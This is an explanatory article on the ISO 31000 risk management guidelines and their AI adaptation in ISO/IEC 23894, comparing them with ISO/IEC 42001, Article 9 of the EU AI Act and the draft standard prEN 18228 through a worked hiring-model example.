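# ISO 31000 and its adaptation for artificial intelligence in ISO/IEC 23894

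## What does ISO 31000 ask an organisation to do?

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risk. It is meant for organisations of any size, in any industry, and for any kind of risk they face, such as financial loss, accidents, lawsuits or unsuccessful products. The current text, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), is sixteen pages long. It contains principles, a framework for organising the work, and a step-by-step process for dealing with particular risks. A later document, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts it for artificial intelligence.

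ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. An International Standard results from an agreement between those bodies (ISO, 2026). Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The range of related standards suggests how general ISO 31000 is. BSI's *RM/1*, the British risk management committee's page, lists standards on legal risk and on youth and school trips.

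### Guidance and requirements

ISO documents use "shall" for requirements, which an organisation must meet to conform to the standard, and "should" for recommendations, which it can depart from for its own reasons. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, sets requirements. The full title of its new edition is "Quality management systems – Requirements" (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*). An outside auditor can check a company against such requirements and issue a certificate.

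ISO 31000 is subtitled "Guidelines", and none of its clauses contain the word "shall". ISO accordingly states on its catalogue page that organisations cannot use the standard for certification, though it can guide internal or external audits. Buyers could easily think otherwise, because the online shop iTeh's page for the standard has a panel headed "Get Certified" with links to certification bodies.

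### The 2009 and 2018 editions and the current revision

A working group under ISO's Technical Management Board prepared the first edition of ISO 31000, which ISO published in 2009. According to *Nuevo marco de gestión de riesgos para las organizaciones*, an article from the Spanish certification company AENOR, it was the first international standard on risk management.

In 2013 a permanent committee, ISO/TC 262, set out to make only minimal changes to ISO 31000. By March 2015, according to Continuity Forum's *Revision of ISO 31000 Risk Management Guidelines*, the working group had concluded that the text needed a fuller revision. The second edition came out in February 2018 and is shorter than the first. The committee revised the principles, gave more prominence to the role of top management, and stressed that managing risk is iterative, so an organisation can go back and change an earlier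 step when it learns something new. It also dropped an annex on "enhanced risk management".

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition after a review in 2023 and later marked it for revision. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Risk management*, dates the start of that work to 11 October 2024. The revision has so far produced a committee draft, a version for study inside the technical committee. Comments on it closed on 1 March 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's entry for ISO's *Risk management*. The national bodies vote on the next draft, which at least 75% of those voting must approve. ISO put no ISO 31000 draft to such a vote in July 2026. ISO's catalogue entry for the draft still carries the abstract of the 2018 edition, so it doesn't show what the third edition will change.

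### Risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. This definition is wider than the everyday meaning of risk, which covers only bad outcomes. It also ties every risk to somebody's objectives, and critics object to this when the subject is AI.

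People usually describe a risk in this sense by its source, the event that might occur, the consequences, and the likelihood. For example, a bakery whose only oven is twenty years old has promised a café 400 loaves by seven every morning. The oven is the risk source, which means something that can give rise to risk, alone or combined with other things. The event would be a breakdown in the night, and the consequences would be a missed delivery and perhaps a lost customer. The likelihood might be a figure, such as one breakdown every two years, or the baker's judgement that a breakdown is "quite possible". ISO chose the word "likelihood" to cover both, because English speakers tend to hear "probability" as a mathematical term.

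Real chains are more complicated, because one event can have several causes and several consequences, and consequences can accumulate or set off others. An event can also be the source of a further risk, or it can be something expected that doesn't happen, such as a flour delivery that never arrives. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, so the oven's yearly service is one. In a note to the definition, ISO warns that controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume.

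### The eight principles

The purpose of risk management, for ISO, is to create and protect value. Eight principles describe what it looks like when an organisation does it well:

- integrated: it is part of everything the organisation does;
- structured and comprehensive, so that results are consistent and comparable;
- customised to the organisation and in proportion to its circumstances;
- inclusive: stakeholders take part early enough for their knowledge and views to count;
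- dynamic: it keeps up as risks appear, change and vanish;
- based on the best available information, with open acknowledgement of that information's limits;
- attentive to human behaviour and culture;
- continually improved through experience.

A stakeholder is any person or organisation that can affect a decision, can be affected by it, or believes it is affected. The bakery's stakeholders include the café and the neighbour who worries about fire.

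### The framework

The framework is the arrangements leaders use to assign authority, allocate resources and review how the organisation manages risk. It covers the whole organisation, while the process deals with particular risks.

Under the 2018 text, top management is accountable for managing risk, and an oversight body, such as a board of directors, is accountable for overseeing that work. Leaders should issue a policy or statement that commits the organisation to an approach and covers, among other things, how it deals with conflicting objectives. They should name "risk owners", who have both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk, and provide the staff, skills, tools and training. To keep risk management from becoming a separate function that decision-makers ignore, ISO also recommends finding out who actually makes the organisation's decisions, and where and when they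 make them, and changing the decision-making procedures where necessary.

Leaders should then periodically measure whether the framework is working and fix any gaps. A small firm may have much of this under other names, and ISO expects it to adapt what it already has.

### The process, step by step

ISO notes that the process is iterative "in practice", although diagrams usually show it as a sequence. An organisation can apply it to a whole strategy or to a single project.

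The organisation should communicate and consult throughout the risk management process. It communicates to help people understand the risk and the reasons for a decision, and consults to gather feedback and information that can shape the decision. Both activities should respect confidentiality and privacy. They matter especially when the organisation sets its criteria and when it evaluates risks, because people with different interests are likely to disagree at these points.

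The organisation next sets the scope, context and criteria. The scope covers the activity being assessed, the objectives and decisions involved, what is left out, and the time and resources available. The external context includes law, the economy, technology, contracts and the expectations of outsiders. The internal context includes strategy, culture, staff, data and systems. ISO points out that organisational factors can be a source of risk.

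Risk criteria are the terms by which an organisation judges how much a risk matters and whether to accept it. To set them, it must decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, how to account for time, how to treat risks that combine or follow one another, and how much risk it can bear. The bakery might decide that it can accept one missed delivery a year but not two in the same month. The criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and its stakeholders' views. Under ISO 31000, the organisation should set them at the start of the assessment, then keep reviewing them and amend them if necessary. This is sensible because circumstances change, but it also allows a manager to loosen a criterion that a risk has just failed to meet, and the standard contains no specific safeguard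 against that.

Risk assessment follows and has three parts. The first is identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks that might help or hinder the organisation's objectives, including risks whose sources it does not control. People doing this should look at threats and opportunities, weak points, changes in the context and early signs of new risks. They should also consider the limits of their knowledge and their own biases and assumptions.

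In risk analysis the organisation tries to understand each risk and, where appropriate, to put a level on it. The work can be in words, in numbers or in a mixture, and as detailed as the purpose and the available information justify. ISO lists six factors to consider. For the bakery they would come to roughly these:

- how likely the oven is to fail, and how likely a failure is to cost it the customer;
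- what kind of loss that would be, and how large;
- how much else depends on the oven, and through what connections;
- how the danger changes with time, for instance in the busy weeks before Christmas;
- how well the existing controls, such as the yearly service, really work;
- how far the answer would shift under different assumptions, and how confident the baker is in it.

The analyst should document disagreements, assumptions and the weaknesses of the method, and report them to the decision-makers. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It advises using a combination of techniques in such cases but gives no further guidance.

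Risk evaluation means comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria. It can lead to a decision to do nothing further, keep the existing controls, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, or reconsider the objectives. Reconsidering the objectives can take the organisation back to the beginning. If the bakery decides that it should never have promised delivery by seven, it has a different set of risks to assess. Someone at the appropriate level should validate the outcome of the evaluation.

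Risk treatment is choosing and carrying out a response. There are seven options, and an organisation can combine them:

- Avoid the risk by not starting the activity, or by giving it up. The bakery ends the café contract.
- Take the risk, or take more of it, to pursue an opportunity. The bakery signs a second café before it can afford a second oven.
- Remove the risk source. It scraps the old oven and buys a new one.
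- Change the likelihood. It has the oven serviced every three months.
- Change the consequences. It arranges to borrow a neighbour's oven in an emergency.
- Share the risk. It buys insurance against lost business.
- Retain the risk by informed decision. It carries on as before, knowing what could happen.

Taking more risk belongs on the list because the definition of risk includes good outcomes. Retaining a risk leaves the bakery as exposed as ignoring it would, but it means someone looked at the risk and chose to keep it. A record of who decided, and why, is therefore the main evidence an outsider would have that the organisation didn't simply overlook the risk.

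To choose a risk treatment, the organisation weighs the benefits against the cost, effort and drawbacks. ISO adds that the justification should consider obligations, voluntary commitments and stakeholders' views as well as economics. A treatment plan then sets out the reasons for the choice, who approves the plan and who carries it out, the actions and their timing, the resources, the constraints, the measures of success and the reporting.

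After treating a risk, the organisation checks whether the treatment worked and decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains, is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats the risk again. Treatments can fail, and they can also create new risks. For example, a second oven on the same old wiring might start a fire. If no option reduces the risk enough, the standard recommends recording the risk and keeping it under review. Stopping the activity is the first option on the list and is always available, but no clause makes it the default when the other options are insufficient.

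The organisation should monitor and review every stage, with clear responsibilities for doing so, and may revisit any earlier step in light of what it learns. If the repair log shows three breakdowns in a year, the estimate of one every two years was wrong, and the baker has to redo the analysis. Recording and reporting give decision-makers and overseers the information they need. The organisation should fit its reports to their readers and consider cost, frequency, timeliness and the sensitivity of the information.

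### What the organisation must decide for itself

ISO 31000 does not set an acceptable level of risk, a scale for likelihood or severity, or a list of outcomes that an organisation must never risk. Each organisation sets these in its own criteria. Two bakeries could follow every recommendation with equal care, and one could retain a risk that the other spends thousands to remove. If a company says it "follows ISO 31000", outsiders learn how it reaches decisions. They would have to see its criteria to learn how much risk it tolerates, and the standard recommends but does not require that the company communicate those criteria to stakeholders.

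ISO also leaves the choice of method to organisations, advising them only to pick appropriate tools and techniques. The bibliography of ISO 31000 has a single entry, IEC 31010, *Risk assessment techniques*, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical standards. IEC 31010 describes methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. ISO sells the 2019 edition in a bundle with ISO 31000, and an organisation starting from nothing would probably need both. An organisation can still follow ISO 31000 without using any technique in IEC 31010, which is listed only as further reading.

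## What does ISO/IEC 23894 add for AI?

ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the general process of ISO 31000 and adds advice for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. ISO and IEC published it in February 2023. Its editor, Deussen (2022), described it in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* as guidance only, with no requirements and no basis for certification.

McGarr, BSI's lead for digital standards, writes in the blog post *ISO/IEC 23894* that the committee behind the standard thought AI did not need its own risk management principles. McGarr's reason was that the generic approach had already worked in every sector. The post gives no evidence of how well it had worked for AI.

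### How the text follows ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894 uses the same clause numbers as ISO 31000, so clause 5.5 deals with implementing the framework in both. Under most headings in the AI document, the first sentence states that the guidance in the matching ISO 31000 clause applies. Some clauses then add advice about AI, but eight of the twelve sub-clauses on the framework contain only that sentence, including those on implementing, evaluating and improving it. A company that wants to check whether its arrangements for AI risk are working therefore needs both documents, because ISO/IEC 23894 only refers to ISO 31000 on that subject.

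The definitions also come from ISO 31000, so "risk" means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) notes that some other standards use the word only for bad outcomes, which often causes confusion. In product safety, for instance, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a hospital buys a model that reads X-rays, a safety engineer who calls its risk low means that it is unlikely to injure patients badly. A risk manager using the ISO 31000 sense might mean that the hospital is likely to meet its targets, and both could be right about a model that harms a few patients.

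### Changes to the eight principles

ISO/IEC 23894 lists the eight principles of ISO 31000 in a table, with the implications for AI beside each one. It adds guidance for five of them. For the other three (integrated, structured and comprehensive, customised), the entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". These three concern how an organisation arranges its own work, which probably depends little on the technology.

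The longest of these is about including stakeholders. AI can affect many people, including some with no previous connection to the organisation, so ISO/IEC advises seeking a dialogue with varied groups inside and outside it. These groups can point out people whom the training data represents badly. They can also explain what they need to know about a system, which will differ between a regulator and a business owner. Where a system makes decisions automatically, they can help settle where a human should check its work and what counts as fair or biased.

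Risk management should also be dynamic, because AI systems, customers' expectations and the law all change. A system that keeps learning from new data after its release can behave differently in June from the version the company assessed in January, even though nobody decided to change it. This kind of change is less familiar than the slow, roughly predictable wear of a product such as an oven. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends setting up structures to look for new risks, uses and technologies.

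ISO 31000 says that risk management should use the best available information, but information about AI systems can be scarce. A fire insurer has decades of claims data, while a company with a new AI system may have only a few months of records, from a version it has since replaced. ISO/IEC 23894 therefore advises developers to track how people use their systems after release, and users to keep records for as long as they run a system. Contracts and intellectual property rights can prevent a developer from seeing what its customers do, in which case the developer should record the restriction as part of its risk management.

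On human and cultural factors, ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to examine how an AI system interacts with existing social patterns, and how this affects matters such as privacy, employment, freedom of expression and human rights. For example, a model that learns from a company's past hiring decisions can repeat the prejudices of the people who made them. On continual improvement, the standard briefly adds that organisations should take account of previously unknown risks and follow AI research and other organisations' successes and failures.

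### Additions to the framework and the process

Under the framework additions, top management should name people with the authority to deal with AI risks and consider how it tells stakeholders about its AI risk policy. The other additions mostly concern the organisation's external and internal context. Some are obvious, such as checking for laws on AI, but others are easier to miss. For example, a supplier that guarantees a level of accuracy can break its contract if the system keeps learning and becomes less accurate. A developer may also find that it has no right to use the data it trained its model on.

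ISO/IEC 23894 includes an item on the external context that has no counterpart in ISO 31000. When an AI system replaces an existing system, the organisation can compare the risks of the two, including whether the change shifts risk from one group of people to another. Without such a comparison, a company may reject a model for making mistakes that its staff make more often.

CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the identical European edition, mentions deskilling and loss of expertise within an organisation where AI increasingly supports human decisions. This can also weaken human review as a control. If recruiters see only a model's shortlist for three years, they get little practice at reading unsorted applications and may be worse at spotting the model's errors when asked to check it. People can also use ready-made AI tools to build a system without fully understanding its limitations.

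CEN-CENELEC's text begins its advice on the risk management process with the individual AI project. It emphasises this level because some AI technologies are complex, opaque and unpredictable. The project team should report problems and lessons to the people who manage risk for the whole organisation. A company with twelve AI systems would thus have twelve narrow assessments that inform a broader one.

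The company first has to know that it has twelve AI systems, so it should document where it develops or uses AI and include this inventory in its risk management. This may be the most practical addition in ISO/IEC 23894, since staff can start using an AI service without telling anyone, which leaves its risks unassessed.

An AI system can also affect more people than the organisation first expected, including people in other parts of society, so the organisation may have to consult people other than its customers, staff and suppliers. The US standards agency NIST compared ISO/IEC 23894 with its own framework for managing AI risk and identified only the clause on communication and consultation as having no counterpart in that framework.

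ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk identification in more detail than ISO 31000. The table of contents of Standards Australia's edition of the same text (2023) lists five parts: assets and their value, risk sources, potential events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. An asset is anything of value that the risk could affect. Deussen's slides divide assets into those of the organisation, of individuals and of society, so a company using a hiring model would list an applicant's chance of a job as well as its own reputation.

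According to the same slides, however, the document concerns risks to the organisation, and effects on individuals, society and the environment are considered as part of managing those risks. The applicant's lost chance is on the list, but how much it counts depends on the objectives and criteria the company has chosen. The slides give the same seven treatment options as ISO 31000.

### The three annexes

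Annex A contains objectives that an organisation might have for its AI systems. A company that never made fairness an objective could overlook unfairness without misapplying the definition of risk. A ready-made list makes that less likely. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, from the American standards body, gives all eleven:

- fairness
- safety
- privacy
- security
- robustness, which means that a system keeps working when conditions change
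- accountability
- transparency and explainability
- a limited impact on the environment
- maintainability
- enough good data for training and testing
- expertise in AI

Some of these protect people outside the organisation, and some, such as maintainability, mainly help the organisation itself. They can also conflict. For example, to check a hiring model for fairness, a company may need to collect data on ethnicity, which many applicants would prefer to keep private.

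Annex B covers risk sources, in seven groups. Each could lead to a failure like the one beside it here:

- Complexity of environment. A self-driving car meets a flooded road, and its training data contained no floods.
- Lack of transparency and explainability. A bank cannot find out why its model refused a loan, so it cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake.
- Level of automation. A car hands control back to a driver who has two seconds to react and was looking at a phone.
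- Machine learning. A shop's model predicts demand from last year's sales, customers' habits change, and the shop orders the wrong stock.
- System hardware. A faulty memory chip alters a stored number and with it the model's output.
- System life cycle. Police search surveillance footage for suspects with software that a social network built to find faces in holiday photos. An error that was a nuisance in the photo album can now lead to an arrest.
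- Technology readiness. A factory adopts a technique so new that nobody has a record of how it fails.

These groups overlap. The loan model is opaque because of the kind of machine learning it uses, so an analyst could reasonably put the problem under either heading. The overlap does little harm as long as the analyst finds the problem.

A more serious weakness is that the lists predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a further document, China's standards body objected that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI. It also found the guidance on analysis too coarse, because it does not specify the consequences of these risks or the factors that affect their likelihood. Its examples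 included false but convincing answers, attacks through the instructions that users type, and easier access to knowledge about weapons. A careful analyst could fit most of these into the seven groups, but a checklist is supposed to help the analyst think of them in the first place. ISO/IEC's draft of the same name (2026) had reached the committee stage by May 2026.

Annex C matches the steps of the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life, from the first idea through design, testing and operation to retirement. McGarr considers it the document's main practical tool. The mapping is an example that organisations can adapt. It is useful because the same step involves different work at different stages. During design, a team identifying risks can examine the training data and still change it easily. Once the system is running, the team has complaints and error logs to work from, and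 a change may mean withdrawing a product that people rely on. At retirement, the organisation may lose knowledge that existed only in the system.

### A worked example: a hiring model

A company uses a model to screen 10,000 job applicants a year. The numbers in this example are fictional, and another company could choose differently at every step.

**Scope and context.** The company finds the model in its AI inventory and opens a project-level assessment. It limits the scope to the first screening and leaves out interviews. Its objectives are to fill vacancies with suitable people, save recruiters' time and treat applicants fairly. The context includes discrimination law, and the stakeholders include the applicants.

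**Criteria.** At first the company sets only a financial criterion. It will treat a risk if the treatment costs less than the loss the treatment is expected to prevent.

**Identification.** The assets are the company's money and reputation, the applicants' chances of a job, and society's interest in fair access to work. The risk source is the training data, which is mostly about past employees from the majority group. The event is that the model rejects a suitable applicant. The consequences are that the applicant loses an opportunity, the company loses a good candidate, and somebody may bring a discrimination claim. The existing control is a recruiter who glances through some of the rejections.

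**Analysis.** Of the 10,000 applicants, 2,500 are suitable, and the model wrongly rejects 125 of them:

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrongly rejected | 80 | 45 |
| Error rate | 4% | 9% |

At the majority's rate of 4%, the model would have wrongly rejected 20 minority applicants, so the gap of five percentage points means that it wrongly rejected 25 more. The company's lawyers put the chance of a successful claim at 2% a year and its cost at €2 million, which gives an expected loss of 0.02 × €2,000,000 = €40,000 a year.

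Both kinds of figure are hard to obtain. Someone has to read the rejected applications to find out how many applicants were suitable, and that person may share the prejudices in the training data. The 2% is a professional guess. Analysts should report such weaknesses along with the results.

**Evaluation and treatment on money alone.** The company could retrain the model on more representative data and have recruiters reread borderline rejections, at a cost of €60,000 a year. Even if this removed all chance of a claim, it would cost €20,000 more than the expected loss, so the company retains the risk by informed decision. This result depends heavily on the lawyers' guess of a 2% chance. At 3%, the expected loss would equal the €60,000 cost. The calculation also treats a small chance of losing €2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €40,000, which is unwise for a company that a €2 million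 claim would bankrupt.

The 25 people have almost no influence on this decision because they matter only through the chance of a claim. If the lawyers thought nobody would ever sue, the expected loss would be zero however many people the model wrongly rejected.

**The same risk with a fairness criterion.** Suppose the company had consulted applicants at the start and set a second criterion that the two error rates may not differ by more than two percentage points. The analysis produces the same figures, but at the evaluation step the five-point gap fails the criterion, so the company can no longer just retain the risk. It pays the €60,000, and the minority error rate falls from 9% to 5%, or from 45 people to 25. The gap is now one point, so the company accepts the residual risk, which includes 105 suitable people whom the model still rejects each year.

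ISO/IEC 23894 is compatible with either decision. Annex A lists fairness, and the standard encourages a company to ask stakeholders what fair means, but the company decides whether to adopt the second criterion.

The company could also have met the criterion, as worded, by making the model worse for the majority. Raising that group's error rate to 7% would narrow the gap to two percentage points, but it would reject another 60 suitable people and help nobody. To rule this out, the company could add a limit on each group's error rate.

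**Monitoring and review.** A year later the company measures the gap again and gets one percentage point. Because there are only 500 suitable minority applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 3 points, so the company cannot conclude from one year's data that the underlying gap is below two. It can combine several years of results, but only while the model and the mix of applicants stay much the same. If it retrains the model, it has to start measuring again.

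## Does following these standards satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act?

Following ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 is not enough to satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act, although much of the work counts towards both. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act's requirements mostly concern the AI system. European standards bodies are writing a separate risk standard to support the Act's requirements.

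### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a certifiable management system standard, like ISO 9001. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems can apply for a certificate. Some of the requirements are specific to AI risk, while others, such as having a policy, training staff and carrying out internal audits, would be much the same in a standard on quality or information security.

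The organisation must have a process for assessing AI risks that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. The assessment must cover consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and compare the risks with the organisation's criteria.

For risk treatment, the organisation decides which controls it needs and then checks its choice against Annex A, which lists 38 controls under nine headings. These include a way for staff to report concerns about an AI system and a record of where data came from. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each one. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

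ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, which ISO 31000 does not have as a separate step. The organisation must assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. The company with the hiring model would have to consider how a wrongful rejection affects an applicant, even if it expected no lawsuit.

ISO/IEC 23894 helps with the risk assessment because ISO/IEC 42001 has little advice on how to find risks. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 briefly lists objectives and risk sources and refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for more detail. A company could use the longer lists in ISO/IEC 23894 to identify risks, and its life-cycle table to decide when to look for them. ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 guidance on impact assessment, would be more useful for the impact assessment.

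Following ISO/IEC 23894 does not earn a company a certificate, because the standard has no requirements for an auditor to check. It also covers only part of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, so a company could follow every recommendation in it and still fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because it lacked a statement of applicability. A company could also pass that audit without using ISO/IEC 23894, as long as its own method of assessing risk met the requirements.

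A certificate shows that auditors sampled the organisation's records and practices and found that it had the required processes and was using them. It covers only the scope stated on it, so a buyer should check that this includes the team that built the product.

Certification does not show that a particular AI system is accurate, safe or fair. The company in the hiring example could hold a certificate even if its model had a five-point gap in error rates between the two groups. An auditor could object if the company had skipped the impact assessment or ignored its own criteria, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for the gap.

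### What Article 9 of the AI Act demands

The EU AI Act is a law whose most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A model that screens job applicants normally counts as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of every high-risk AI system to have a risk management system for it. The provider is whoever develops the AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. If the hiring company bought its model, the supplier is the provider.

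The provider has to keep the following work going for as long as the system exists:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after the system's release;
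- adopt measures to deal with the risks.

The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

A user of ISO 31000 would recognise most of these steps. The larger difference is how the provider chooses a response. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and to give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. In the hiring example, the company at first retained the risk because treatment cost more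 than the claims it expected. That comparison would not be enough to justify retaining the risk under Article 9, which refers to technical feasibility and does not mention the provider's expected losses.

### How presumption of conformity works

Article 9 does not specify how to estimate a risk to a fundamental right or how much testing is enough. Since 1985 the EU has generally kept such technical detail out of its product laws and left it to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission made its request for the AI Act in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards.

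When a standard is finished, the European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system does not comply.

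Adoption by a European standards body is not enough to show that a standard satisfies the EU AI Act. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that these bodies could in theory adopt a standard that was blank or gibberish. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the European Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman.

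Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider could meet Article 9 with a process built from ISO/IEC 23894. The provider would itself have to show that the process covered everything the article requires.

### Why the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 does not provide it

CEN-CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 word for word in 2024, as EN ISO/IEC 23894. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. A buyer could easily mistake the letters "EN", which mean that it is a European Standard, for approval under the Act.

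The Commission may also be unable to cite ISO/IEC 23894 as it stands. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's in-house Joint Research Centre, describes what standards for the Act would need to contain. The brief gives its authors' views, not necessarily the Commission's. It does not mention ISO/IEC 23894 by name, but two of its points apply directly.

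Documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. If a standard only recommends testing, a provider could follow it without testing anything, and its untested system would still receive the presumption.

Existing international standards also tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals, a difference the brief calls fundamental. Changing every "should" in ISO/IEC 23894 to "shall" would therefore not be enough to satisfy the Act. Organisations would then have to manage risks to their own objectives, but they would have to consider the people affected only as far as those objectives included them.

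ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions not aligned with the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires, and has asked for a new standard for such systems. The Joint Research Centre thought that the new standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO's approach lets a company choose to put people first, as the hiring company did with its fairness criterion, but the Act is meant to protect applicants whatever the company chooses.

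### The draft for Article 9

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for this purpose, prEN 18228, where "prEN" marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026 version) is for providers of AI systems and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It takes its approach from product safety, including the definition of risk as the probability and severity of harm.

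Harm means injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. In the definitions reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, an online catalogue entry for the draft, interference counts even if it causes no loss or the person affected does not know about it. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these harms.

In the hiring example, discrimination against the 25 additional minority applicants is itself the harm under the draft, even if none of them ever finds out or sues. The recruiters' saved time is not part of the risk, though ISO 31000 would treat it as a good effect on objectives.

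The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations in which people are exposed to them. In the hiring example, the unrepresentative training data is a hazard, and people are exposed to it when the model screens their applications. The provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, deliberate or not. For instance, a manager might use a model designed to rank applicants to decide which existing staff to dismiss.

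After estimating and evaluating the risks, the provider tests the system and applies controls. The draft has one clause on testing, including tests under real-world conditions, and another on a hierarchy of risk control, an order of preference among measures. The Act's order puts design first. For the hiring model, the provider would try to correct the training data before relying on a recruiter to catch mistakes or on a warning in the manual.

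After applying controls, the provider evaluates each residual risk and then the overall residual risk of the system, because small risks can add up. For example, a model might be slightly less accurate for women, for older people and for people with foreign qualifications, but within the limit for each group. An older woman with a foreign degree could be affected by all three errors. After release, the provider has to collect and review information about the system in use.

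Fundamental rights are the part of the draft least familiar to product safety engineers. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. An annex covers setting criteria for such interference. Engineers routinely accept a small probability of injury, but it is hard to see how a provider could set an acceptable probability of violating an absolute right.

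ISO 31000 has an annex of its own in the draft. It is one page long and only informative, so it adds no requirements. The main differences between the two documents are these:

| | ISO 31000 | prEN 18228 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Guidelines for any organisation | Requirements and guidance for providers of AI systems |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
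| What it protects | The organisation's objectives | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Choice of response | Seven options, in no fixed order | Controls in an order of preference |
| Testing | No separate clause | A clause of its own |
| Acceptable level of risk | The organisation decides | The provider decides, using objective criteria |

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

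One objection to the last row of the table is that the draft requires objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so the company still decides how much risk other people should bear. A supplier of hiring models could set its limit at a six-point gap in error rates, and the model in the example would pass.

A standard that covers every kind of high-risk AI system arguably cannot set numerical limits. A limit on the gap between two groups' error rates makes sense for a hiring model but not for software that controls a lift. The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards need not prescribe specific measures for every system, though it wants clear requirements for processes and outcomes. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

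The draft also gives the provider less freedom than ISO 31000. It defines acceptable risk by society's current values and says that consulting affected people is useful when setting criteria. So the supplier would need a better argument for its six-point limit than the cost of retraining.

These replies answer only part of the objection. Outside bodies check many medical devices before sale, but under the AI Act the provider of a hiring model assesses its own conformity. If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, a provider could set the limit, judge its own model against it and benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought the limit too generous would have to prove its case, and the standard would give it no figure to compare the limit with. Sector-specific standards could supply such figures.

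### The position in December 2026

The Commission has so far cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider must have rather than risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard in support of the Act. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has no presumption of conformity with Article 9.

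The draft standard prEN 18228 went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026 for national standards bodies to comment and vote on. iTeh Standards lists it at the enquiry stage, without a result, and gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Providers will also need prEN 18229-1, an unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, because prEN 18228 requires them to follow some or all of it.

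Delays of this kind have already changed the law. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's own list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives both dates.

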